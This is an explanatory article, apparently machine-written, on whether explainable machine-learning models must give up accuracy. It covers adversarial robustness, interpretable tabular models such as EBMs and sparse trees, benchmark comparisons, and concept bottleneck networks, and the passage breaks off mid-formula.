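# Explainability and performance in AI: the trade-off, and whether adversarial robustness can improve both

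## Accuracy, explanation and robustness, and the claims that connect them

Machine-learning models turn inputs, such as a loan application or a photograph, into outputs, such as a credit decision or a label. Developers mostly judge a model by how often its outputs are right, but two other demands have become research fields of their own. Explainable AI studies how people can find out why a model produced a given output. Adversarial robustness concerns what happens to a model's outputs when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Many people who work on explainable AI believe that a model people can understand will be less accurate. Work on adversarial robustness has suggested that a model that withstands attack is also easier to explain, and some researchers now propose pursuing robustness and explainability together, with little loss of accuracy and little extra computing time.

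### Accuracy with and without an attacker

A model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it gets right. High clean accuracy does not protect a model against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make the model get them wrong. In one demonstration, researchers 3D-printed a toy turtle with a texture that made Google's object-detection software classify it as a rifle from every angle.

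The attack budget, written ε (epsilon), quantifies "slightly" by setting the largest change the attacker may make. It is meaningful only with a stated norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. Under the L∞ norm, the size of a change is the largest amount by which any single feature moves (a feature is one part of the input, such as a pixel or an applicant's age). A budget of 0.2 then lets the attacker move every feature by up to 0.2 at once. The L2 norm measures straight-line distance, so an attacker who moves one feature by the full 0.2 cannot move any others.

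Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still gets right when an attacker may alter each of them within the budget. For a classifier f, an input x with true label y counts as a success only if

f(x + δ) = y for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Since δ = 0 is among the permitted changes, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Evaluators can seldom check every δ, so they usually run an attack that searches for a harmful one, and a poor search makes a model look more robust than it is. Readers can therefore learn very little from a robust accuracy figure without knowing the norm, the budget and the attack.

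### What counts as an explanation

People can explain a model's output in two ways. They can build an interpretable model, which is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches its output. Or they can train whichever model predicts best and then use a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for building interpretable models and gives a fuller definition of interpretability. It depends on the domain, she writes, but usually means a constraint on the model's form, such as using few variables, having effects that add up, or requiring the output to rise whenever a certain input rises. For tabular data, she often measures interpretability by sparsity, meaning a small number of variables or rules, because people can hold only about seven items in mind at once.

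For images, the usual post-hoc explanation is an attribution map, also called a saliency map, which rates how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Many of these maps start from the input gradient, which measures how fast the model's output changes as each part of the input changes. If s is the model's output score, the gradient's entry for feature i is ∂s/∂xᵢ. A large positive entry means that raising that pixel's value raises s, so an attacker who wants to reduce s can use the same gradient to choose which pixels to lower. Much of the supposed link between robustness and explanation depends on the input gradient.

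Papers that report "better explanations" do not always mean the same thing by "better". A faithful explanation matches what the model computes, whether or not it looks sensible. A stable explanation changes little when the input changes slightly. A human-looking explanation picks out what a person would, such as the dog's outline in a photograph of a dog.

An explanation can easily have one of these properties without the others. A method that returned the same picture for every input would be perfectly stable and would explain nothing. A faithful explanation of an erratic model will be unstable, because the model's computation changes between neighbouring inputs. An explanation can also look human without showing why the model chose one label over another. Rudin shows two nearly identical attention maps for one photograph, one giving the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky and the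 other the evidence that it is a transverse flute. A reader who saw only the husky map would probably have found it convincing.

Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to check from outside, because an explanation can match a model's outputs without showing how the model produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can mimic one that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin argues that ProPublica summarised the predictions without learning how COMPAS made them. She adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in 10 percent of cases, and the person relying on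 it does not know which cases those are.

### Where the trade-off claim came from

The statistician Leo Breiman gave the classic statement of the trade-off in his essay "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (Breiman, 2001). The essay contrasts statisticians who assume that a simple random process generated their data, and estimate its parameters, with a small minority who treat the process as unknown and ask only how well an algorithm predicts new cases. Breiman belonged to the minority, and he complained that the majority's readable models often predicted badly.

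His main example was the decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability, and recalled showing a group of Colorado judges a tree of the causes of court delay. One branch singled out "District N" as slow, and on his way out he heard a judge say he had known those people were dragging their feet. For prediction, he gave trees only a B. He gave random forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability. A random forest grows perhaps a hundred trees, with some randomness in each, and combines their predictions by majority vote, which nobody can trace through that many trees.

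Breiman based the grades on error rates across ten data sets. The forest always made fewer errors than the single tree, but by very different margins. The forest's error rate was 24.2 percent against the tree's 25.3 percent on diabetes records, 2.9 against 5.9 percent on breast cancer records, and 6.2 against 17.1 percent on images of handwritten digits. Breiman concluded that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods" and named the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma, after the maxim that simpler is better. He proposed aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works, and said that from a goal-oriented point of view there was no dilemma.

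These figures show the accuracy lost by using one kind of interpretable model, a single tree grown by a method published in 1984, not by using interpretable models in general. In the same essay, Breiman pointed out that a data set with 30 variables allows about 140,000 different five-variable regressions, and that many of them will usually fit within 1 percent of the best. He saw this as a problem, because the models differ in which variables appear to matter. But it is also a reason to hope for better interpretable models, since when so many models are nearly tied for best, some of them may well be simple.

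The claim reached a much wider audience through a chart from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA started a program on explainable AI in 2017, and its call for proposals the year before included the chart, which plots learning performance against explainability. Deep learning is at the accurate but opaque end, decision trees are at the readable but inaccurate end, and the other techniques lie in between. David Gunning created the program and was its first manager. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, he and Aha describe "an inherent tension" between performance and explainability and call the chart "a notional graph". DARPA used the chart to present the problem it wanted to fund people to solve, and a second version adds a target region where new techniques would be more explainable and still perform well.

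Rudin's main objection to the chart is that it plots no data. Its axes have no units, and it does not identify a data set or a version of any algorithm. She asks whether comparing the 1984 tree method with a deep network of 2018 would be a fair test of interpretable models, if that is what the two ends of the chart represent. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict. She reports that complex classifiers and much simpler ones often show no significant difference in performance on properly prepared, structured data with meaningful features, such as medical or criminal records. For example, a three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes predicts re-arrest as well as COMPAS, which draws on more than 130 factors.

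She also argues that interpretability can improve accuracy. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms run on a fixed data set differed by at most 1 percent. The team made larger gains when it could read a model, notice a problem in the data, fix it and train again. Its most accurate final predictors were sparse. A chart that compares algorithms on one fixed data set does not show the gains from correcting the data.

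Her argument shows that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is not inevitable. It is weaker as a general estimate of how much accuracy interpretable models lose, because much of it draws on problems she worked on herself, and she grants that in computer vision deep learning brings major gains and interpretability is much harder to define. Breiman's numbers fit her view only loosely. The gap between the forest and the tree is largest for pixel images and small for the diabetes records, as she would expect, but on glass samples described by nine variables the forest still beat the tree by 8.4 percentage points. Only a comparison with modern interpretable methods can show how much of such gaps remains, and such benchmarks now exist.

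### A linear model under attack

Rudin observes that if the people who fill in the COMPAS survey mistype 1 percent of entries, more than half of the 130-entry surveys will contain a mistake. If errors are independent, the figure is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 percent, compared with about 2 percent for a model with two entries. Her concern is clerical error, but the point also bears on robustness to attack, because every input a model uses is another place where something can go wrong. An attacker does more damage than a careless typist because he can push all the inputs in the harmful direction together.

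Take a model that adds up 51 features and answers "yes" when the total is above zero. One feature has a weight of 2 and the other fifty have a weight of 0.1 each:

s = 2x₀ + 0.1(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₅₀)

The attacker may change each feature by up to 0.2, an L∞ budget. The best attack lowers every feature by the full 0.2, which lowers the score by 0.2 times the sum of the weights, or 0.2 × (2 + 5) = 1.4. The large weight accounts for 0.4 of this and the fifty small ones for 1.0.

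Suppose an input scores 1.2, with 0.8 from the large weight (x₀ = 0.4) and 0.4 from the small ones (each feature at 0.08). A short explanation would name only the large feature, which accounts for two thirds of the score. Each of the fifty omitted features contributes less than 0.01, but together they account for more than 70 percent of the change an attacker can make to the score. The attack lowers the score to −0.2, and the answer changes to "no".

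If the developer deletes the small weights, the same input scores 0.8 and the attacker can lower the score by only 0.4, so the answer doesn't change. The one-line explanation is also now complete. This one change makes the model more robust and its full explanation shorter, but it loses any accuracy the fifty features provided. If they held real information, the model will now be wrong on some ordinary inputs that the full model got right.

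By 2004, researchers had noted that spammers could beat linear spam filters with a version of this attack. It involved padding messages with "good words", each of which counted only a little in the message's favour.

Whether deleting the small features helps depends on their values, however. Their weights alone don't decide it, because a feature's contribution to the score and its usefulness to the attacker both grow in proportion to its weight. Deletion helps here because each small feature has a value of 0.08 and the attacker can change it by 0.2, which is enough to reverse its contribution. If the values had been 0.3, deleting the features would have made this input easier to flip. The result also depends on the norm. With an L2 budget of 0.2, the attacker can no longer change every feature by the full 0.2. The largest shift in the full model's score is then 0.2 × √(2² + 50 × 0.1²), or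 about 0.42, and the full model is safer than the one without the small features.

| | All 51 features | Large feature only |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the attack | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Largest shift, L∞ budget of 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Lowest score, L∞ budget of 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Largest shift, L2 budget of 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Lowest score, L2 budget of 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.40 |

A linear model is also unusually easy to explain. Its input gradient is its list of weights, which is the same for every input, so a map of the gradient is faithful and stable. In a neural network, the gradient can differ sharply from one input to the next.

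### Three claims to test

The EU's AI Act will soon set requirements for accuracy, explanation and robustness in "high-risk" systems sold in the European Union, a category that includes remote biometric identification and AI in some regulated products. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, such a system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output", deployers being the organisations that use it. Its instructions must state the accuracy and robustness to expect, the computing resources it needs and, where applicable, its technical means of explaining its output. The Commission's text of *Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In that article, "robustness" mostly means resilience to errors and faults, while adversarial examples come under cybersecurity and require countermeasures "where appropriate".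 Neither article sets a minimum score or demands an interpretable model, and neither applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, partly because the technical standards were late.

Whether a developer can meet such demands together, and at what price, turns on three claims.

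- **Explainability costs accuracy.** Among the models available for a task, those that people can follow get fewer ordinary inputs right. In the linear example this is the information lost with the fifty small weights.
- **Robustness brings explainability.** The usual route to robustness is adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked versions of its own training inputs. If this leads a model to drop many weak features, as the developer did by hand above, its gradients and attribution maps should become easier to read. Whether they also become more faithful is a separate matter.
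- **The two together come cheaply.** A developer can have a robust and explainable model with little loss of clean accuracy and little extra computing. The linear example offers no support for this one, because deleting weights costs no computing at all and the loss of accuracy depends entirely on what the deleted features knew.

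## Interpretable models for tabular data and the accuracy they give up

Tabular data has one row per case and one column per feature, such as a loan applicant's income. It is the easiest kind of data for testing whether explainability reduces accuracy, because the columns usually mean something to a person and because researchers now have much stronger interpretable models than the 1984 decision tree in Breiman's comparison. Two of the best known are explainable boosting machines, which can use every column but restrict how the columns combine, and optimal sparse decision trees, which restrict the size of the whole model.

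### A sum of curves

Like a linear model, an explainable boosting machine (EBM) adds up one contribution per feature, but each contribution can follow a curve of almost any shape:

s = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Here b is a constant and each f is a curve learned from the data. If the model predicts a number, s is the prediction. If it predicts yes or no, the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Statisticians call models of this form generalized additive models.

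Boosting means building a prediction out of many small corrections. An EBM makes them one feature at a time:

1. The algorithm starts from the average outcome and computes the error for every training case.
2. It fits a very small decision tree to those errors, and lets the tree split on the first feature only.
3. It multiplies the tree's correction by a small number, the learning rate, and adds the result to the first feature's curve.
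4. It recomputes the errors and moves to the next feature. After the last feature it goes back to the first, often for thousands of rounds, until predictions on held-out cases stop improving.
5. It adds up all the trees for each feature. Since they all depend on that one feature, their sum is a single curve that a person can plot.

The small steps affect how the model divides an effect between overlapping features. Suppose patients stay in hospital for 10 days on average, 14 if they are over 60 and 6 if they are not. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first tree for age raises the prediction for older patients by 0.4 days, which leaves 3.6 days unexplained. If the table also has a "pensioner" column that marks exactly the same people, the next tree adds 0.36 days to that column's curve. By the end of training, age accounts for about 2.1 of the 4 extra days and "pensioner" for about 1.9. With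 a learning rate of 1, age would have accounted for all 4 days because it came first. The two models would make the same predictions, and each set of curves would faithfully explain its model, but a doctor could not learn from either set how retirement affects a patient.

In *Fitting Explainable Boosting Machines in R with the ebm Package*, Greenwell contrasts an EBM's exact explanations with the approximate ones that post-hoc methods give for other models. To explain a prediction, a person reads one value off each curve and adds the values to get the score.

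An EBM loses accuracy mainly on interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. The algorithm can add terms for a few pairs of features, and a person can view each term as a heat map. But it has no term for a three-way interaction, such as a danger that arises only when a patient takes three particular drugs together, which a large ensemble of ordinary trees can learn. An EBM is also harder to interpret when the table has many columns, because 100 columns produce 100 curves, and a person can inspect each curve but can hardly keep them all in mind.

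### The best small tree

A small decision tree is easier to understand, because a person can work through it by hand. The usual algorithm for growing one is greedy, meaning that it picks the split that helps most at each step and never revises it. This can fail badly. Suppose a drug helps only men over 60 and women under 60. Splitting by age alone or by sex alone leaves two groups, each with half its patients helped by the drug and half not. Neither split improves the predictions, so a greedy algorithm has no basis for choosing one, although a tree with four leaves (end points) would classify every patient correctly.

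An optimal sparse tree avoids this by scoring whole trees. The algorithm looks for the tree with the lowest value of

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of leaves)

where λ is the price of a leaf. With λ = 0.01 and 1,000 training cases, each extra leaf must correct at least 10 cases to pay for itself.

There are far too many trees to score one by one, but the algorithm can prove that most of them aren't worth checking. A leaf with 8 errors is never worth splitting, since even a perfect split would correct only 8 cases. The algorithm can also rule out many trees at once. Suppose the best tree so far has 4 leaves and 90 errors, for a total of 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. If a partly built tree already has 4 leaves and 100 errors in leaves that won't be split further, its total can't fall below 0.14, so the algorithm discards every tree that grows from it. When no trees remain to check,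 the best one found is provably optimal.

However, these trees are optimal only for the training data and the chosen λ, not necessarily for new cases. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026) compared one such method, GOSDT (Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees), with greedy trees on 79 datasets. GOSDT's trees had far fewer nodes, but the greedy trees predicted slightly better. One likely reason is that GOSDT works only on yes-or-no columns, so a developer must first split numeric columns such as age and income at a limited set of thresholds.

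GOSDT also took roughly 100 times as long to train. Billa and colleagues call this an "interpretability tax", but their results show that it does not apply to every sparse model. Lasso, a form of linear regression that pushes many weights to zero, also produced much shorter models than ordinary linear regression, yet it trained quickly and its accuracy did not differ significantly. The long training time comes from searching through combinations of splits. The team ran every method on a single processor core and limited each final training run to five minutes, so even the slow methods were practical at this scale.

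### Why a simple accurate model often exists

A better search helps only if there is a good simple model to find. The argument that there often is one starts from the Rashomon set, which contains every model that is nearly as good as the best. If L(f) is the loss of model f (a measure of its errors), f* is the best model in a class F, and θ is a margin that the developer chooses, then the Rashomon set is

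{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr, in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, give conditions under which this set must contain a simple model. Suppose that every complex model in F has a simple model within some small distance of it, as a smooth curve can be closely approximated by a step function. Suppose also that the Rashomon set is large enough to contain some complex model and every model within that distance of it. Then the set contains a simple model, whose loss is within θ of the best. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which simple model it is.

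Noise in the outcomes makes the Rashomon set larger. Two models might be wrong on 5 and 10 percent of cases when outcomes are fully predictable. If chance flips 30 percent of the outcomes, a model's error rate goes from e to 0.3 + 0.4e, so the two models are wrong on 32 and 34 percent of cases. The gap between them shrinks from 5 percentage points to 2. If the Rashomon set includes every model within 2 points of the best one, the noise brings the weaker model into the set.

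Noise also makes the remaining gap harder to detect. On 1,000 test cases, the standard error of a measured error rate is about 0.7 percentage points when the rate is 5 percent and about 1.5 points when it is 33 percent. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise* (Semenova et al., 2023) builds on this effect. Rudin explained the steps in an April 2026 keynote, which INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026) reports. Noisy outcomes make loss estimates more variable, and complex models then do worse on new data. Practitioners then choose simpler classes of model, and good models make up a larger share of those classes.

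Rudin's example in the keynote was a public competition on credit data from the scoring company FICO. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box, meaning a model too complex for people to follow, and then explain it. Her team instead built scoring systems that fit on a single slide and matched the accuracy of the black boxes. She argued that earlier researchers had blamed simple models for the failings of the algorithms used to fit them. Her group now computes sets of near-optimal trees, so users can browse them and pick one that fits what they know about the domain.

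The argument is much weaker where the inputs nearly determine the outcome, as with handwritten digits, because noise there does little to narrow the gap between models. How noisy a problem is also depends on which features the dataset includes. An outcome that looks random from two columns may be fairly predictable from two hundred, and a complex model may then be more accurate than a simple one.

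The kind of noise matters as well. If re-arrest is partly a matter of chance, the weaker model in the example above is only 2 points less accurate. But if the outcomes are certain and clerks have recorded 30 percent of them wrongly, the weaker model's true error rate is 5 points higher, even though the gap measured on the test data is only 2 points.

Finally, a model in the Rashomon set can still be up to θ less accurate than the best model. Over a million loan decisions, a margin of 1 percentage point could mean 10,000 more mistakes. A developer can use the theory to judge whether to expect a simple model within the margin, but needs experiments to measure the actual loss.

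### What the comparisons count

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) takes the optimistic view that most algorithms predict about equally well on tabular data. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing seven kinds of additive model with seven other common models on 20 datasets. It used 68,500 training runs to search for good settings for each model, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" on tabular data.

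That shows readable models don't always lose, but they may still be slightly less accurate on average. The result also depends on which models they are compared with. *GAM(E) CHANGER OR NOT?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022), a smaller forerunner, compared five additive models with six others. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, those six included linear or logistic regression and a single decision tree, which are readable themselves, so beating them doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model.

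Researchers at the business school INSEAD and the University of Antwerp used a stricter definition of a readable model: a few rules, a small tree or a short linear formula. They compared such models with black boxes on nearly 100 classification datasets. *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* in the school's magazine, INSEAD Knowledge, reports that a readable model could replace the black box without a loss of accuracy on almost 70 percent of the datasets. On the other 30 percent or so, the readable models were less accurate, but the article doesn't state by how much, or how small a difference the researchers treated as none. Depending on that threshold, a loss of half a point on most datasets could count as a widespread trade-off or as no trade-off at all.

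The study by Billa and colleagues is larger, with 216 datasets, but it can't measure the trade-off because it includes no black boxes. The team counts all sixteen entries as interpretable, nine for regression (predicting numbers) and seven for classification. The study does measure how much accuracy people lose by choosing a simpler model within that group. In regression they lose a good deal. EBMs came first, followed closely by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, and plain linear models were near the bottom. In classification the EBM had a slight lead, naive Bayes (a simple probability model) did badly, and the other five were hard to separate. Developers can therefore often use the most readable method for classification without losing much accuracy, but they usually can't for regression.

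Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024), in *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, did find a trade-off. They predicted daily bicycle counts in four cities from the weather, public holidays, lockdowns and new bike lanes. They fitted a small, a large and a tuned version of each type of model, then ranked all the models from easiest to hardest to interpret, first by type and then by number of parameters.

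Among the interpretable models, those that were harder to interpret tended to predict better. The rank correlation between difficulty and R² (a measure of fit that is at best 1) was 0.36, compared with −0.05 among the black boxes. When the researchers kept only the tuned models, the correlation was 0.38 for interpretable models and 0.2 for black boxes. The effect among interpretable models was small, with R² rising by about 0.004 for each step up the difficulty ranking, and the researchers warn against generalising beyond this data.

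Obster and colleagues and Kruschel and colleagues mostly compared different ranges of model flexibility, which is why their results seem to contradict each other. Replacing a very simple model with a flexible but still readable one tends to improve predictions, as the regression results of Billa and colleagues also show. Going from a flexible readable model to a black box brought much less improvement on the bicycle data, and Kruschel and colleagues found no consistent gain from it. The DARPA chart, which shows accuracy falling steadily as explainability rises, fits the first step better than the second.

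### The gap to the best current models

All these comparisons depend on the black boxes available at the time, and black boxes have improved quickly. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) maintain *TabArena*, a public leaderboard. They checked 1,053 datasets by hand and kept 51, excluding data such as duplicates, tables made from images and datasets with leaked answers. For most models, they tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives, and also combined several versions of the same model into an ensemble. The EBM's own developers chose the range of settings for the EBM, so its score should be close to the best it can do.

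The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, as in chess. A default random forest has a rating of 1,000, and a lead of 400 points means that a model should win on about 10 datasets for every one it loses. Elo counts wins, however narrow, so the leaderboard also lists "improvability". evaluma's *Distance from the Best*, the documentation of a model-comparison tool, defines this as the average percentage by which a model would have to cut its error to match the best model on each dataset. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, published the standings of 99 entries in autumn 2026, and these are the ones that matter most here:

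| Entry | Elo | Average rank | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 6.2 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees), tuned and ensembled | 1,411 | 38.7 | 17.1% |
| EBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,254 | 55.0 | 20.6% |
| EBM, default | 1,192 | 61.7 | 22.2% |
| Random forest, tuned and ensembled | 1,173 | 63.5 | 22.7% |
| Random forest, default | 1,000 | 79.2 | 28.0% |
| Linear model, tuned and ensembled | 988 | 80.1 | 33.8% |

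The EBM now rates higher than the random forest, the model Breiman graded highest for prediction. With both models at default settings, the ratings imply that the EBM should outperform the random forest on about three datasets out of four. People who still use random forests on tabular data because they expect opaque models to be more accurate would, on average, get better predictions from the interpretable EBM.

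Boosted trees are a harder test for the EBM, and LightGBM should beat it on about 71 percent of datasets, though usually not by much. If the average improvability figures described a single dataset, LightGBM's error would be about 4 percent lower than the EBM's. In mid-2025, when LightGBM was among the top three models in the first results of Erickson and colleagues, that gap was close to all the accuracy lost by choosing a readable model.

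Choosing an EBM now means giving up more accuracy, because tabular foundation models are more accurate than the earlier alternatives. Developers train these networks in advance, mostly on huge numbers of artificial tables. A user then gives the network a new table in which some outcomes are known, and it predicts the rest without further training. By the same rough calculation, the error of one such model, Kumo-Tabular, is about 17 percent lower than the EBM's, and it should beat the EBM on about 98 percent of datasets.

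These percentages don't convert directly into clean accuracy. For yes-or-no outcomes, for instance, TabArena scores a model by how often it rates a random positive case above a random negative one. *TabTune* (2025) compares models by accuracy and estimates that foundation models typically lead boosted trees by 2 to 4 percentage points. That estimate predates the strongest current models, and it may overstate the lead of some older ones. *TabTune* ranks OrionMSP above boosted trees, but OrionMSP's rating on the TabArena leaderboard is 1,085, well below those of both LightGBM and the EBM.

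The leaderboard may slightly overstate the accuracy of a single, readable EBM because it tests ensembles, and averaging the probabilities from several additive classifiers generally produces a model that is no longer a simple sum of curves. On the other hand, Erickson and colleagues didn't allow anyone to improve the features between runs, so the benchmark misses gains like those Rudin's team made by correcting the electrical grid data. The leaderboard also has no entry for optimal sparse trees, so it can't show how much accuracy people lose by insisting on a model that fits on one page.

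Foundation models might become easier to explain. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes a "very limited understanding" of how TabPFN, a leading family of these models, computes its predictions, although its experiments found some interpretable structure inside the network. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) replaced the last step of such networks so that every prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes. A loan officer could then see which past applicants counted towards a decision, and how much. On 55 datasets, the altered models did about as well as existing foundation models. The weights faithfully describe only the last step, so they show that the model treated two applicants as similar but don't explain why.

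### Whether the choice is technical or ethical

Many philosophers of machine learning assume that people must choose between accuracy and interpretability, and that only moral or social values can settle the choice. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, argue that in certain settings knowledge-related aims, such as true beliefs and accurate predictions, are enough to settle it. They point out that nobody has proved that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, whereas mathematicians have proved that certain measures of fairness conflict with one another.

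Grote and Buchholz argue that a real trade-off has to meet two conditions. The two aims must be impossible to satisfy together, and the choice between them must be hard, meaning that each option is better in some respects and neither is as good as the other overall. A developer can avoid the trade-off if either condition fails. Following Rudin, Grote and Buchholz argue that the first can fail when the data are structured and the features meaningful, because a simple model may then be as accurate as any other. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as a case where the second fails. Accuracy clearly comes first there because the system's purpose is prediction and biologists can test its outputs in the laboratory.

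Grote and Buchholz also consider the more radical option of denying that interpretability has any value. User studies, including one by Bell and colleagues, have cast doubt on whether readable models help people, but Grote and Buchholz think the participants and settings were too artificial to settle the question.

The benchmarks weaken the first way of avoiding the conflict, which works on datasets where a readable model ties with the best black box and the developer can take the readable one. On TabArena, which consists of structured data, the best black boxes now have a clear lead on average. A developer can therefore no longer assume that the conflict disappears because the data is structured. They have to test both kinds of model on the problem at hand, and repeat the test when better black boxes come out. This part of the question is technical, as Grote and Buchholz claim.

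The second escape works only if the purpose is already fixed. AlphaFold's was, but lending serves different purposes for different people. Suppose an opaque model would wrongly refuse 500 fewer good borrowers a year than an EBM, while the EBM would give every refused applicant an exact reason to check and dispute. An experiment can establish the figure of 500, but not whether those 500 people should be refused loans so that every refused applicant can have a reason. US legislators have partly answered that question through the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which, as INSEAD Knowledge notes, requires lenders to explain why they refused credit. Grote and Buchholz require only that the purpose be "well specified", but in a case like this, specifying the purpose means making that ethical decision.

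## Neural networks designed to be readable and the capability they lose

The interpretable models in the tabular comparisons rely on columns that are meaningful on their own. A loan officer can read a curve for income, but nobody could learn much from a curve for the red value of a single pixel. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, and a slight movement of the camera changes nearly all of them without changing what the photograph shows. Text has the same problem because language models split it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a token such as "bank" means little without the tokens around it.

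A neural network computes its own features from the raw inputs, layer by layer, and a person would need to read those features to understand the network. To make them readable, developers have mainly either trained the network to compute features that people have already named or removed most of its connections so that a person can trace the rest.

### Predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model predicts in two steps. A network g turns the input x into scores for a list of human concepts, and a second, usually much simpler, model f turns those scores into the output:

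ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried this on knee x-rays and bird photographs. Their x-ray model scored ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and used the scores to grade arthritis. Their bird model scored 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and used them to choose among 200 species. A radiologist who disagrees with the bone-spur score can overwrite it and see how the grade changes. The team compared three ways of training:

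- **Independent.** g learns the concepts from the images, while f learns the output from the true concept labels. The two parts work together only after training.
- **Sequential.** g learns the concepts first, and f then learns from g's predicted scores, errors included.
- **Joint.** Both parts learn together by minimising (output error) + λ × (concept error). With a small λ, the network can distort the concepts if that improves the output.

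| Model | X-ray grade, typical error | Birds, share of species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The x-ray models lost no accuracy, probably because radiologists use the same ten signs to assign the grade. On birds, independent and sequential training reduced clean accuracy by more than 6 percentage points, while joint training reduced it by 2.4. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that, in general, the choice of concepts limits how far anyone can reduce this trade-off. If two species share all 112 attributes, f can't distinguish them using only those attributes.

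### Information that leaks through the concepts

In practice, f can often tell them apart because a concept score is a number, not a yes or no. Suppose g gives "black wings" a score of 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for ravens. A person reads both as "yes", but f can learn to separate the species by the small difference in scores. Researchers call this leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as how much a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor given only the true concepts.

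On the bird data, that excess may be very large. Koh and colleagues had cleaned up noisy attribute labels by majority vote within each species, so every photograph of a species has the same labels, even for a tail that is out of view. A network can therefore get every concept right by recognising the species and looking up its attributes, instead of using the attributes to identify the species, as intended. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) used the original labels for each photograph, which disagreed with the species-wide labels in about 18 percent of cases. A classifier that received only the original labels named the right species 37.5 percent of the time, whereas reported accuracy for concept models is commonly above 70 percent. The paper doesn't treat 37.5 percent as a strict upper limit, since a single crowd worker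 labelled each photograph and a network may pick up evidence that a yes-or-no label omits.

To find out where the extra accuracy came from, Saralajew and colleagues made each concept score depend on one small patch of the photograph. They measured how well a simple classifier could name the species from the scores alone. Its accuracy was 72 percent when the network could use the whole photograph and 43 percent when it could use only patches of 33 by 33 pixels. Joint training raised the 43 percent to 55 percent, but concept accuracy fell from 90 to 71 percent. When trained on species-wide labels, even the patch-limited network scored wing, body and tail attributes mostly from the bird's head, which is the best guide to the species.

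Leaked information can also bypass the scores. Concept embedding models, a popular variant, give each concept a whole vector of numbers, but a user sees only one score per concept. The audited model named the species correctly 76.9 percent of the time, while a classifier using only the visible scores reached 69.7 percent. When the team blurred the body part that a concept describes, the predicted species changed in 19 percent of cases. The concept's score fell by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a person watching the scores would have seen almost no reason for the change.

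Newer work tests for leakage directly. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces a model's concept scores with the true values, which should raise accuracy if the model predicts from the concepts. Accuracy rose for the paper's own design and two earlier ones, but fell sharply for a "label-free" design. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found nearly twice as much leakage in a concept embedding model as in a standard concept bottleneck. An energy-based design scored close to zero, but only because it ignores its concepts and predicts the label from the image, so a low leakage score alone doesn't show that a model is readable.

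The loss for a classifier that actually bases its predictions on visible attributes is therefore probably larger than the 2.4 points measured on birds. It is probably smaller than the drop from 72 to 43 percent, because small patches also make the attributes harder to recognise.

### A concept layer in a language model

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, has built a language model on the same principle. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Just before the output, a concept module divides the network's internal vector h into three parts:

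h = k + u + ε

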